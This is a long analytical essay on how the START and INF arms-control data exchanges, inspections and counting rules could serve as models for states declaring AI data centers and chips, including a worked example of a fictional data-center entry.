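# Arms-control data exchanges in START and INF as models for declaring AI computing power

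## The treaties and the proposal to declare AI computing power

In an arms-control data exchange, states tell one another what weapons they hold, how many and where, and update that information as it changes. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, wrote the most detailed exchanges into the INF (1987), START I (1991) and New START (2010) treaties. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bases, sent an updated list at fixed intervals, reported changes in between, and let the other side's inspectors check the list on site.

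Several researchers have since proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence under which states would declare their large data centers, and the specialized chips inside them, in much the same way. It is not obvious that this approach suits data-center hardware. The treaties covered weapons that governments owned and kept in service for decades, whereas data-center hardware is a commercial product that private companies mostly own and replace every few years, and its chips are interchangeable.

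### What the three treaties limited

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, along with the launchers. They had 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometers and three years to destroy the rest, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate. The ban was based on range and launch mode, so it covered missiles with conventional warheads but not missiles fired from ships. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the treaty entered into force on June 1, 1988, and the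 two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019, over a Russian cruise missile that it said violated the treaty.

START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) capped long-range weapons instead of abolishing them. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on July 31, 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving strategic weapons in four new states, which delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 5, 1994. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the main ceilings for each side as 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. Negotiators set the number of accountable warheads for each weapon by rule, so a bomber equipped only with bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead however many it could carry. START I expired on December 5, 2009.

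Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010 (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). It entered into force on February 5, 2011. The treaty limited each party to 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2017). The original term was ten years, and the parties extended it by five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

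Nothing has replaced New START. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally for a year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington let the treaty lapse without a formal reply. Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that Moscow would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but this statement of intent is not backed by any data exchange. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no negotiations under way that month. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin discussed nuclear weapons together in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at the first summit of its kind. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports a promise of further dialogue on nuclear risks but no arms-control agreement. China has little reason to accept a cap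 because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

The INF Treaty banned certain missiles, so once the destruction period was over, a single one anywhere was a violation. START I and New START capped the number of missiles instead. A missile in a silo was legal, and an inspector who saw one learned little without knowing how many others existed and whether this one was on the declared list. Most AI proposals would let states keep and use many chips, so they are closer to the START treaties, which were harder to verify.

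### Declare, update, notify, inspect, consult

The three treaties followed the same cycle, which started with a *declaration*, a formal statement of which *treaty-limited items* (the objects that a treaty counts, caps or bans) a state held, how many, and where. The INF declaration was a memorandum with numbers, site diagrams and photographs that described both sides' forces as of November 1, 1987. Each government saw the other's data before it signed the treaty. Under New START, the declaration came later, within 45 days of entry into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

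Any such list starts to go out of date immediately, so under START I and New START the parties exchanged a *data update*, a complete new version, every six months. Between updates they sent *notifications*, each reporting one change or planned event. INF notifications covered every movement of a missile or launcher, and the scheduled date and completion of each destruction. They went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that Washington and Moscow had agreed in September 1987 to set up. According to the White House, the purpose was to maintain a continuously updated database against which each side could check whatever else it observed.

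Those other observations came partly from *national technical means*, a state's own satellites, radars and remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The Soviet Union also had to open the garage roofs at bases for a permitted missile, the SS-25, up to six times a year on short notice, so that American satellites could look for banned SS-20s inside. The rest came from inspectors, who tested the first declaration in a *baseline inspection* soon after a treaty took effect and carried out *short-notice inspections* of declared sites in the years that followed. The Arms Control Association counts 335 inspections by the United States and 243 by Russia in START I's first seven years.

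If a party's observations did not match the other side's declared data, it could raise the discrepancy in a standing body of both governments. Under INF, this body was the Special Verification Commission, where the parties could argue over a discrepancy but had no judge to settle it.

Nearly all of these measures applied to an SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. Moscow listed the missile by site in the memorandum, and American inspectors could count it there in 1988. Moscow sent a notification before a crew took it to the destruction site, where American inspectors could watch it being destroyed. Another notification confirmed the destruction, and the next update listed one missile fewer. Removing any of these steps would take away most of the value of the others, because inspectors need a declaration to know what number to expect, and they have to be able to inspect the sites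 to check that the declaration is true.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that nuclear verification has two main kinds, distinct in theme and in practice, and that AI thinkers tend to move freely between them as if they were the same.

One is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. Baker (2023) summarizes the routine in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A state declares the amount and location of all the nuclear material on its territory, and inspectors visit the declared facilities, take measurements and keep watch. Their main concern is *diversion*, the secret removal of declared material to an undeclared use or place. Panda and McKeon describe this as verification within a state and note that writers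 on AI usually apply it to how a country's computing power is used to train or run models.

The other kind is arms control between states, such as START and INF, in which rivals agree on limits for themselves and then check each other. Panda and McKeon stress that these checks have no standard form because each agreement has its own protocol. The INF Treaty allowed very intrusive inspection, whereas a network of remote sensors monitors for nuclear tests.

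IAEA inspectors work for an international organization, and most of the states they visit have given up nuclear weapons and do not inspect anyone in return. START inspectors were officers of the rival power, and each side accepted their visits because its own officers could make the same ones. The IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material, which reactors consume and transform, whereas the START parties counted objects.

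Data centers resemble nuclear power stations in being commercial plants with ordinary uses, but the most important parties to an agreement would be the United States and China, each wanting to check the other, as Washington and Moscow did under INF and START. Baker draws on both kinds of precedent. He compares the likely burden of inspecting data centers with what states accept from the IAEA. He also argues that states could tolerate revealing where their data centers are, citing both declared nuclear energy facilities and the weapon bases that Washington and Moscow disclosed to each other. He labels each precedent, but the civilian nuclear one is weaker, because a government that accepts an international agency's inspectors at a power station may still refuse a rival's inspectors at a site it regards as strategic.

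### Chips, clusters and data centers

An *AI chip* is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, as training and running a large AI model requires. Engineers mount several chips in a server, stack servers in racks and join the racks with fast network links. A *cluster* is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one task. A data center is the building that supplies the power and cooling. It may hold one cluster, several clusters, or ordinary computers not used for AI. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often convert a mix of chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

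Companies use much of this hardware for both training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a finished model answers requests. A declaration of chips therefore shows what a state could do with them, but not what it is doing. This gap hardly mattered for missiles, because the treaties limited possession and the weapons' purpose was well known. An agreement that restricts certain training runs would also need checks on how chips are used, and a list of chips and sites could only be a starting point for those checks.

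### The proposals that rely on declarations

Baker wrote the first long study of the comparison and reported finding no earlier research that looked closely at verification. He considers only training on large numbers of specialized chips, where checking seems most tractable. He concludes that two substantial preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators had already managed. The first is to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. The second is to set up an early, incomplete verification system that governments could tighten quickly once they had the will. He supports the second recommendation by noting that the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

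His optimism also rests on the track record of the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of INF, START I and New START. They had no known major failures, though an undetected violation would not appear in that record.

Later work filled in the machinery:

- Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten verification methods in 2024, from satellite imagery to data-center inspections, for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers.
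- Baker returned to the subject in 2025 with colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, and proposed six layers of checks that combine features inside chips, devices attached to them and information from staff.
- Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford examined in the same year how states could verify one another's AI activities while protecting sensitive information.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, argued in a 2025 report that physical access to data centers can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet.
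- MIRI's draft treaty of late 2025 goes furthest, with a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify their use.

These proposals differ on how much to restrict, but all require some account of where the chips are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes placing inspectors alongside the employees of AI laboratories and data centers, where they could question staff and examine the hardware.

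### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, mostly specialists discussed this. In September of that year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and "pacing" became the common word for governing when developers build systems above a given level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that this could happen in one country or internationally, and suggests that domestic rules might come first. Panda and McKeon point out that either approach raises the question of how anyone would know whether competitors at home and abroad were complying.

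Washington and Beijing also began to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the announcement in late September of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel somewhat resembles the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but it would carry news of accidents, and the agenda Bessent described does not oblige either country to declare what chips it has.

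Signals from the Shenzhen meetings later that month were mixed. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. Those restrictions give China a particular reason to be wary of declaring its chips to Washington. Yet on November 20 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A declaration of data centers would do almost nothing to verify that commitment, which concerns how armed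 forces use AI.

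## What a declaration lists

The INF declaration, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), opens with definitions and national totals, then lists both countries' forces by location, and ends with tables of technical data and a list of launch sites for research rockets.

### Totals and categories in the INF memorandum

The totals describe a single day, November 1, 1987.

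| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, non-deployed | 260 | 356 |
| **Intermediate-range missiles, total** | **689** | **826** |
| Launchers for them | 282 | 608 |
| Shorter-range missiles, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range missiles, non-deployed | 178 | 539 |
| **Shorter-range missiles, total** | **178** | **926** |
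| Launchers for them | 1 | 237 |

An intermediate-range missile counted as deployed if it was inside a *deployment area*, a mapped zone around one or more operating bases. A shorter-range missile counted as deployed if it was at an operating base. Slightly more than half of the 2,619 missiles in the table were non-deployed. They were in depots and factories, at training schools or in transit, so a declaration that listed only operating bases would have left them out.

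The memorandum therefore has a category for each kind of place where a missile or launcher might be. The Soviet entries for the SS-20 show how this worked:

- **Production:** the Votkinsk plant had 36 missiles in various stages of manufacture.
- **Storage:** the depot at Kolosovo held 144 missiles.
- **Repair:** the workshop at Bataysk had 11 launchers and no missiles.
- **Test range:** Kapustin Yar also had 11 launchers and no missiles.
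- **Training:** the school at Serpukhov had two of each.
- **Elimination:** Sarny, a site for destroying the weapons, already held 29 missiles and 68 launchers.

The last row lists items in transit. Fifteen American cruise missiles were in transit on November 1, while the Soviet row for the SS-20 reads "NONE".

This list also restricted where missiles could be. Under the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987), every intermediate-range missile had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support facility, or in transit for no more than 25 days. An SS-20 kept anywhere else violated the treaty, even if the national total was correct. Neither side could add or relocate deployment areas or support facilities, except for elimination sites.

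Each operating base has coordinates to the second of latitude and longitude, which fixes a point to within about 30 meters. Most support facilities have coordinates only to the minute, which fixes a point to within a little under two kilometers. The site diagrams show the boundaries of the bases and the agreed support facilities.

Another column, beside those for missiles and launchers, counts support equipment and structures, meaning the vehicles and buildings specific to one missile type. The parties had to destroy these too. The technical tables describe each type. An SS-20 was 16.49 meters long and carried up to three warheads. It weighed 42.7 metric tons in its launch canister, and its launcher was 16.81 meters long. Baker notes that states had to report dimensions so that the other side could identify the weapons. An inspector could measure an object and check it against the declared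 dimensions.

### The entry for Postavy

Postavy, now in Belarus, had the first SS-20 base in the Soviet list. In plain words, its entry reads:

- **Deployment area:** a four-cornered zone, with coordinates for each corner
- **Operating base:** 55°09′47″ north, 26°54′21″ east
- **Missiles:** 9
- **Launchers:** 9
- **Launch canisters:** 9
- **Missile transporter vehicles:** 0
- **Fixed structures for launchers:** 9
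- **Training missiles:** 0

These numbers can be checked against one another. The fixed structures were garages nearly 28 meters long, one for each launcher, and analysts could look for buildings of that size in satellite images. If Moscow had declared nine garages and four launchers, American analysts would have had reason to ask why there were five extra garages.

A second Postavy entry appears much further down, under storage. It lists two more missiles, three launchers, three canisters, ten transporter vehicles and a training missile, at coordinates about a kilometer from the base. Postavy therefore had eleven missiles in total, but the first entry lists only nine.

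### What START I's memorandum added

START I required a much longer declaration than INF because it covered submarines and bombers as well as land-based missiles. The data are current as of September 1, 1990, a date the negotiators chose so that each side could study the other's figures before signing. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, an American commentary, describes four sections of totals and ten annexes, with more data than the INF exchange. The memorandum covers much of the two countries' strategic infrastructure, including facilities that inspectors had no right to visit.

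Some of the additions concern the weapons. The memorandum lists the number of accountable warheads for each existing type of missile. The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* uses these figures for its ceilings, so the declaration was also part of the counting rules.

Other additions helped people use the data. One annex gives both sides' names for each weapon, since the missile the United States called the SS-18 was the RS-20 to the Soviet Union. It also lists the airports where inspectors would land and the routes their aircraft would fly. Another annex, empty at signature, was for facilities the parties had closed, so that former missile bases would stay on record.

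The declarations also distinguished three kinds of gap. "NONE" meant that a party had no such item, a dash meant that the category did not apply to it, and a blank meant that the data did not exist yet but would follow. The distinction matters when a party is under suspicion, because it can lie by writing "NONE" but not by leaving a blank.

The parties did not have to believe each other's figures. Under INF, each government was responsible only for the accuracy of its own data. Under START I, listing a number did not mean the other side had agreed to it, apart from specified exceptions such as the initial warhead figures for missiles. According to the American commentary, this left each side free to challenge an entry later without being told it had already accepted it. An initial declaration could also show a party over a limit. The Soviet Union listed 37 fixed test launchers against a limit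 of 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty took effect.

START I gave less detail or less access in two respects. The US State Department's *Annex J* generally sets coordinates to the nearest minute, adding seconds only where two similar locations were too close together to tell apart. A submarine being overhauled in a shipyard was listed under its home base. The negotiators did this to keep shipyards, with their sensitive equipment, outside the treaty, and they accepted it because satellites could generally track submarines anyway.

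### Why the list goes site by site

An inspection of one facility can show that a site-level report is false, whereas refuting a national total takes knowledge of many facilities. If Moscow had declared only a total of 826 missiles, Washington could have disproved it only by finding an 827th, which would have meant counting every missile in the Soviet Union at roughly the same time. But an inspector could have disproved the declaration of nine missiles at Postavy by counting ten there. Baker makes the same comparison for Russia's long-range missiles.

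The site entries also had to add up to the declared totals. The Soviet memorandum lists 48 operating bases for the SS-20, 39 with nine missiles each and nine with six each, and 13 bases for the older SS-4 with five missiles each. These add up to 470, the declared number of deployed intermediate-range missiles. To understate that number, Moscow would have had to report too few missiles at a named site or leave a site out.

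Detailed false reports are also harder to keep consistent. Baker gives an example from the IAEA's inquiry into Syria, which very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. A government that had reported only a yearly figure for mineral imports would not have exposed these inconsistencies.

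A visit that finds nine missiles at Postavy confirms very little about other sites. A government that expects inspectors there will keep any undeclared missiles somewhere else, so its entry for Postavy will be accurate. Site-level declarations make cheating risky at listed sites and push it toward unlisted ones, where the other side has to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find it.

The same applies to chips. An inspector could count the 16,000 chips declared in a particular hall, but a national total of two million would be almost impossible to check.

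### A form for data centers

The table sets out a possible site entry for data centers. Its last column shows what states would have to register under the most detailed proposal, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI.

| Field | Counterpart in the INF memorandum | Register under Scher and colleagues |
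|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates | Required |
| Building outline | Site diagram | Not listed |
| Chip models and numbers | Missiles and launchers by type | Required |
| Serial numbers | None | Required where available |
| Power capacity | Support equipment, loosely | Not listed |
| Chips in storage or repair | Storage and repair facilities | No separate field, but broken and surplus chips still count |
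| Chips in transit | In-transit row | Separate notice, 14 days ahead |
| Network inside the site | None | Required |
| Links to other sites | None | Partly, through the definition of a cluster |
| Owner and operator | Company names for some plants | Not listed |
| Tenant and remote users | None | Not listed |

The START and INF categories of location, site outline, type and number can be used for AI computing power with hardly any change. So can the categories for storage, repair and transit, which the INF totals suggest should have separate rows. Data centers keep spares and send faulty parts away, so if a declaration covered only running machines, a government could easily avoid declaring others by keeping them in storage, repair or transit.

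The technical tables need more adaptation. A data sheet for each chip model could give its speed and memory, as the INF tables gave length and weight. But inspectors could not confirm those figures from a server's dimensions, because servers of the same size can hold chips of very different speeds. They would need to check markings or serial numbers, or run a test.

Power capacity could serve some of the same purpose as the garages at Postavy. A building with a 30-megawatt supply can run only so many chips, and Scher and colleagues expect the largest data centers to be detectable from their physical footprint and power draw. Listing power capacity alongside the chip count would make a false count harder to keep consistent with what can be seen from outside. Whether declarations could count electricity instead of chips is a separate question.

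The missile form stops being a useful model at the bottom of the table. At Postavy, one army owned the missiles, ran the base and would have fired the weapons. A data center may have a landlord, a company that runs it, another company that owns the chips, and a customer, the *tenant*, who rents the chips. The tenant's engineers may never enter the building or even the country.

Arms-control declarations have covered private companies' sites before. The American entries in the INF data exchange include 52 cruise missiles at a McDonnell-Douglas plant in Florida, 48 at General Dynamics in California, and 16 at a Belgian repair firm. But all of those weapons were for the US armed forces, so the declarations didn't need a field identifying the user.

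Links between sites are a further problem in declaring computing power. Two data centers with a fast enough connection can share a training run and so act as one larger machine. A declaration will not show this if it lists each site separately and has no field for links. Missile declarations did not have this problem, because nine missiles at Postavy and nine at Vetrino made eighteen however well the two bases could communicate.

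### What the proposals ask states to report

Under Article V of the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to register its "covered chip clusters", sets of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this low threshold is meant to cover anything that could help build superintelligence but exclude most household and personal computers. States would have to submit the register to an international technical body and renew it at least every 90 days.

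Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, so the list could be very long. To limit its length, the draft would let the technical body order states to move their chips into fewer places. Under the draft, states should also avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, and it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. The INF Treaty kept its list short by forbidding new bases, but that rule would be hard to impose on an industry that is still building data centers.

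The required fields closely follow those in the missile treaties, but go further on serial numbers and interconnects, the network connections between chips. Scher and colleagues cite START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams as a precedent. They count chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together, so a cluster can span more than one site.

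The main omission from Article V's list of fields is tenants, and the draft would create more of them. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous because cloud customers already work this way. More facilities would then hold hardware whose owners and users are elsewhere, and the list has no field for the owners or the users.

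The draft requires a separate report on how the machines are used. Before any training run above 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, a state would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved. The missile memoranda have nothing comparable. The report would identify only honest users, since dishonest ones would not file it, and inspectors would then want to know who had been renting the machines.

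*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking chips instead of buildings. Every advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and a registry would record its transfers and owners from the factory through the data center to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. The immediate purpose is to keep chips from forbidden countries and customers, but the registry would also supply the ownership information that the draft treaty lacks. The two lists would be more useful together. If the registry shows 500 chips going to a site whose treaty entry has grown by only 300, someone has to account for the other 200. Neither list would show a change of tenant, because renting out a chip does not transfer ownership.

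### A fictional site on the form

Fenmoor is an invented data center, and "Model B" is an invented chip with half the computing power of an H100. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Fenmoor |
|---|---|
| Location and outline | Coordinates to the second; diagram of the fence, two halls, storeroom, workshop and loading dock |
| Landlord | A property fund |
| Operator | A hosting company |
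| Power capacity | 30 megawatts |
| Hall 1 | 16,000 H100s in 2,000 servers, owned by the hosting company; one tenant, a foreign AI developer |
| Hall 2 | 4,000 Model B chips in 500 servers, owned by the hosting company; many tenants, who rent by the hour |
| Storeroom | 240 spare H100s |
| Workshop | 60 faulty H100s |
| Total at the site | 20,300 chips, or 18,300 H100-equivalents |
| Links to other sites | 400 gigabits per second to Oxley, a site with 9,000 H100-equivalents |
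| Remote access | Hall 1: the tenant's engineers abroad. Hall 2: customers anywhere |

Another 80 H100s are on a truck to the manufacturer. They belong in a national in-transit row, as the American cruise missiles did in 1987, and are subtracted from Fenmoor's total when the truck leaves the site.

The upper half of the entry is easy to test. An inspector can count the servers in Hall 1, and if there are 2,300, the entry is false. The power supply allows a rough check from outside. If each installed chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts, which fits a 30-megawatt supply. If the operator had declared only 10,000 chips, about half the supply would have had no obvious purpose.

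The line to Oxley is well above 25 gigabits per second, so under the draft treaty's definition the two sites are one cluster of 27,300 H100-equivalents. If the operator had written "NONE" instead of listing the line, an inspector counting servers would have found nothing wrong. An operator could also connect two sites after the inspector has left, without moving any chips.

The tenant and remote-access fields are even harder to check, because servers look the same whoever is using them. Checking them would require contracts, payment records or network logs, which companies guard much more closely than the number of machines in a hall.

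It also matters which government has to report. The INF parties declared the weapons they possessed, wherever those were, so the United States listed its 108 cruise missiles at Comiso in Sicily and Italy did not have to report them. The draft treaty assigns the duty by territory. The country where Fenmoor stands would declare all 20,300 chips, and the foreign developer's government would declare none, although the company controls 16,000 of them. If both governments had to report the lease, inspectors could compare the two accounts. The chips should still count only once, in the country where they are.

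## What to count: missiles, chips, computing power or electricity

Fenmoor's entry measures the site in three units: 20,300 chips, 18,300 H100-equivalents and 30 megawatts. An agreement that sets a limit has to choose a unit, and that choice determines what inspectors check and what an owner can change without breaking the rules. Missile negotiators had a milder version of this problem. Crews store some missiles in pieces and others in sealed tubes, and the warheads sit under a cover that keeps outsiders from counting them.

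### Rules that made missiles countable

The INF negotiators defined the banned class by range, so that neither side could escape the ban by renaming a missile. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* lists the existing types in Article III. For a ballistic missile not on the list, the range was the greatest distance its owner had tested it to, and for a cruise missile it was the distance the missile could fly before its fuel ran out. If one missile of a type fell within the banned range, every missile of that type was treated as falling within it.

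They also had to decide what counted as one missile. If the owner kept a ballistic missile in separate stages (the rocket sections that burn one after another), the longest stage counted as a complete missile. Some missiles are stored, transported and fired in a sealed tube called a *launch canister*. A canister of the type used for banned missiles also counted as a missile, unless its owner could prove to the other side's satisfaction that it contained none.

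START I had a stricter canister rule. Under Article III in Equipo Nizkor's copy of the treaty, a canister counted as containing a missile from when it first left the plant that loaded it until the missile was launched or removed for destruction. The only exceptions were canisters holding training models or on static display. Each deployed launcher also counted as holding a missile, so an empty silo used up part of a party's allowance. These rules overstated the number of working missiles, but they meant a party gained nothing by removing missiles before an inspection.

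The treaty also set when new missiles and silos began to count. A missile counted once it first left the factory, and a silo counted once the digging and concrete pouring were finished or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

Warheads were the hardest to see, so START I attributed a fixed number to every missile of a type, whatever a particular missile carried. For a new type, the number was the most warheads it had released in a flight test, including simulated releases. Many new types also had a minimum, which made it harder to test a large missile with a few warheads and add more later. The minimum was the number of the lightest tested warheads that would fit into 40 percent of the missile's *throw-weight*, roughly the load it could carry. For example, if a missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and had been tested with three 150-kilogram warheads, 40 percent of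 its throw-weight would be 800 kilograms. That is enough for five such warheads, so the missile would count as carrying five.

Under START, a party could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missile types. But if it took more than two warheads off each missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. New START dropped attribution for missiles and counted the warheads actually on them, as the Congressional Research Service explains, while each nuclear-equipped bomber still counted as one warhead. The totals became more accurate, but inspectors had to look at the front ends of individual missiles to check them.

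START I also required certain items to be *distinguishable* from one another, such as bombers with different weapons and canisters for different missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an American commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the owner chose the distinguishing features, but they had to include a functional difference. If that difference was hidden inside, the owner had to add an external one that inspectors could see. Each side demonstrated the features at exhibitions, and the other could object in the treaty's joint commission.

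A modified missile raised the question of whether it still belonged to its old type and kept that type's warhead number. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* answers it with thresholds. A missile was a *new type* if it differed from every declared type in at least one of these ways:

- the number of stages or the kind of propellant
- launch weight, by 10 percent or more
- length, by 10 percent or more
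- first-stage diameter, by 5 percent or more
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, if the first stage had also changed in length by at least 5 percent

All these rules replaced something hard to see with something an inspector could measure or count. Where the two might differ, the rules usually resolved the doubt against the owner.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The hardest case under INF involved two Soviet missiles: the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, or Topol, whose range of 10,500 kilometers put it outside the treaty. Both travelled on trucks, and the same plant at Votkinsk had made both. *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, from the National Academies Press, calls their outward shapes quite similar. The SS-25 was slightly larger, so American inspectors had to be sure that nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

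The negotiators knew that the SS-25 resembled a banned missile. Article VI let each side produce one permitted type of missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one, provided no other stage was similar. The SS-25's similar stage was its first, so the second was the one to measure.

Moscow also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history of the American inspection agency, US negotiators worried that a canister on a launcher in the field might conceal an SS-20. Measuring the outside of a container can rule out a banned missile only if the container is too small to hold one, and an SS-25 canister was large enough to hold an SS-20.

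The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, set out several physical tests for simpler cases. An object counted as large enough to hold a banned item if each of its dimensions was at least 99 percent of the declared one. Inspectors accepted weights and measurements of declared items that were within 3 percent of the declared figures. At the former SS-20 launcher factory, they could recognize an SS-20 launcher partly by its six axles. An agreed minute of May 1988, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, also mentions measuring stages inside their canisters with an optical or mechanical device, eight times a year at Votkinsk.

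For missiles in the field, the solution was to measure neutrons. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a canister wall. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the strength and pattern of the radiation differed. The procedure had three stages:

1. **Approving the detector.** The Americans brought in three detectors. The Soviet side chose one to buy, and had 30 days after receiving it to say whether inspectors could use that model.
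2. **Taking benchmarks.** In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each, and the Americans picked two of each for measurement. Soviet staff took readings at 57 points on a half-meter grid below the canister, and at further points along its top and side, while the Americans watched. The Americans then chose one canister of each type for opening, to confirm what was inside.
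3. **Testing at inspections.** Inspectors chose up to ten of the grid points and up to four along the top. If every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If any reading was further off, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even if all the canisters passed, the inspectors picked one for opening.

The final step mattered because the detector could count the warheads but could not identify the rocket beneath them, so an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed. The risk that inspectors would choose its canister made this trick less attractive.

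Missiles could therefore be ambiguous too, and the governments took two years after signing to finish the procedure for telling these two apart. They had some advantages that chip inspectors would lack: there were only two types to separate, the difference between them was permanent, and both sides could examine known examples.

In a comparable test for chips, inspectors would run a standard program on a server and check its speed against a benchmark for the declared model. This could expose a slow chip declared as a fast one. It would be worse at exposing the more likely fraud, a fast chip declared as a slow one, because an operator can easily make a fast chip run slowly. A missile crew could not reduce the neutrons a warhead emitted, although shielding might have hidden some of them.

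### Why chips are harder to count

The INF memorandum listed about 2,600 missiles for both countries together. Fenmoor, a mid-sized site, has nearly eight times as many chips, so inspectors there would have to rely on serial numbers and samples.

AI chips are also sold commercially. Nobody could buy an SS-20, so finding even one in a warehouse after the 1991 deadline would have proved a violation. A rack of AI chips may belong to a university, a bank or a reseller, and finding it would be evidence of a violation only if the agreement required its owner to declare it.

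A company could easily avoid a limit on one model of chip by buying another model that did the same work. INF dealt with this problem by defining the banned class of missiles by range, and a chip agreement could similarly define its class by speed. But the other side could check a missile's range by watching flight tests with radar and satellites, whereas a chip's speed is a figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, and it depends on the kind of arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. If an agreement didn't specify the precision, the parties could disagree by a factor of two about the same chip's speed.

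A size threshold for declaring clusters gives owners a reason to divide their hardware, because small clusters can be pooled into larger ones. Two clusters of 12 H100s each fall below a threshold of 16, but together they have 24, and joining them may take only a cable. Missile counts did not have this problem because they had no minimum and included every missile.

AI chips also change faster than missiles did. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union still had 65 deployed SS-4s, a type it had started replacing with the SS-20 in the 1970s. Data centers replace their chips every few years, and a new generation is often more than twice as fast as the one before. Under a rule like START I's, which defined a new type by differences of 5 to 21 percent, every generation would be a new type and would need its own data sheet and conversion factor.

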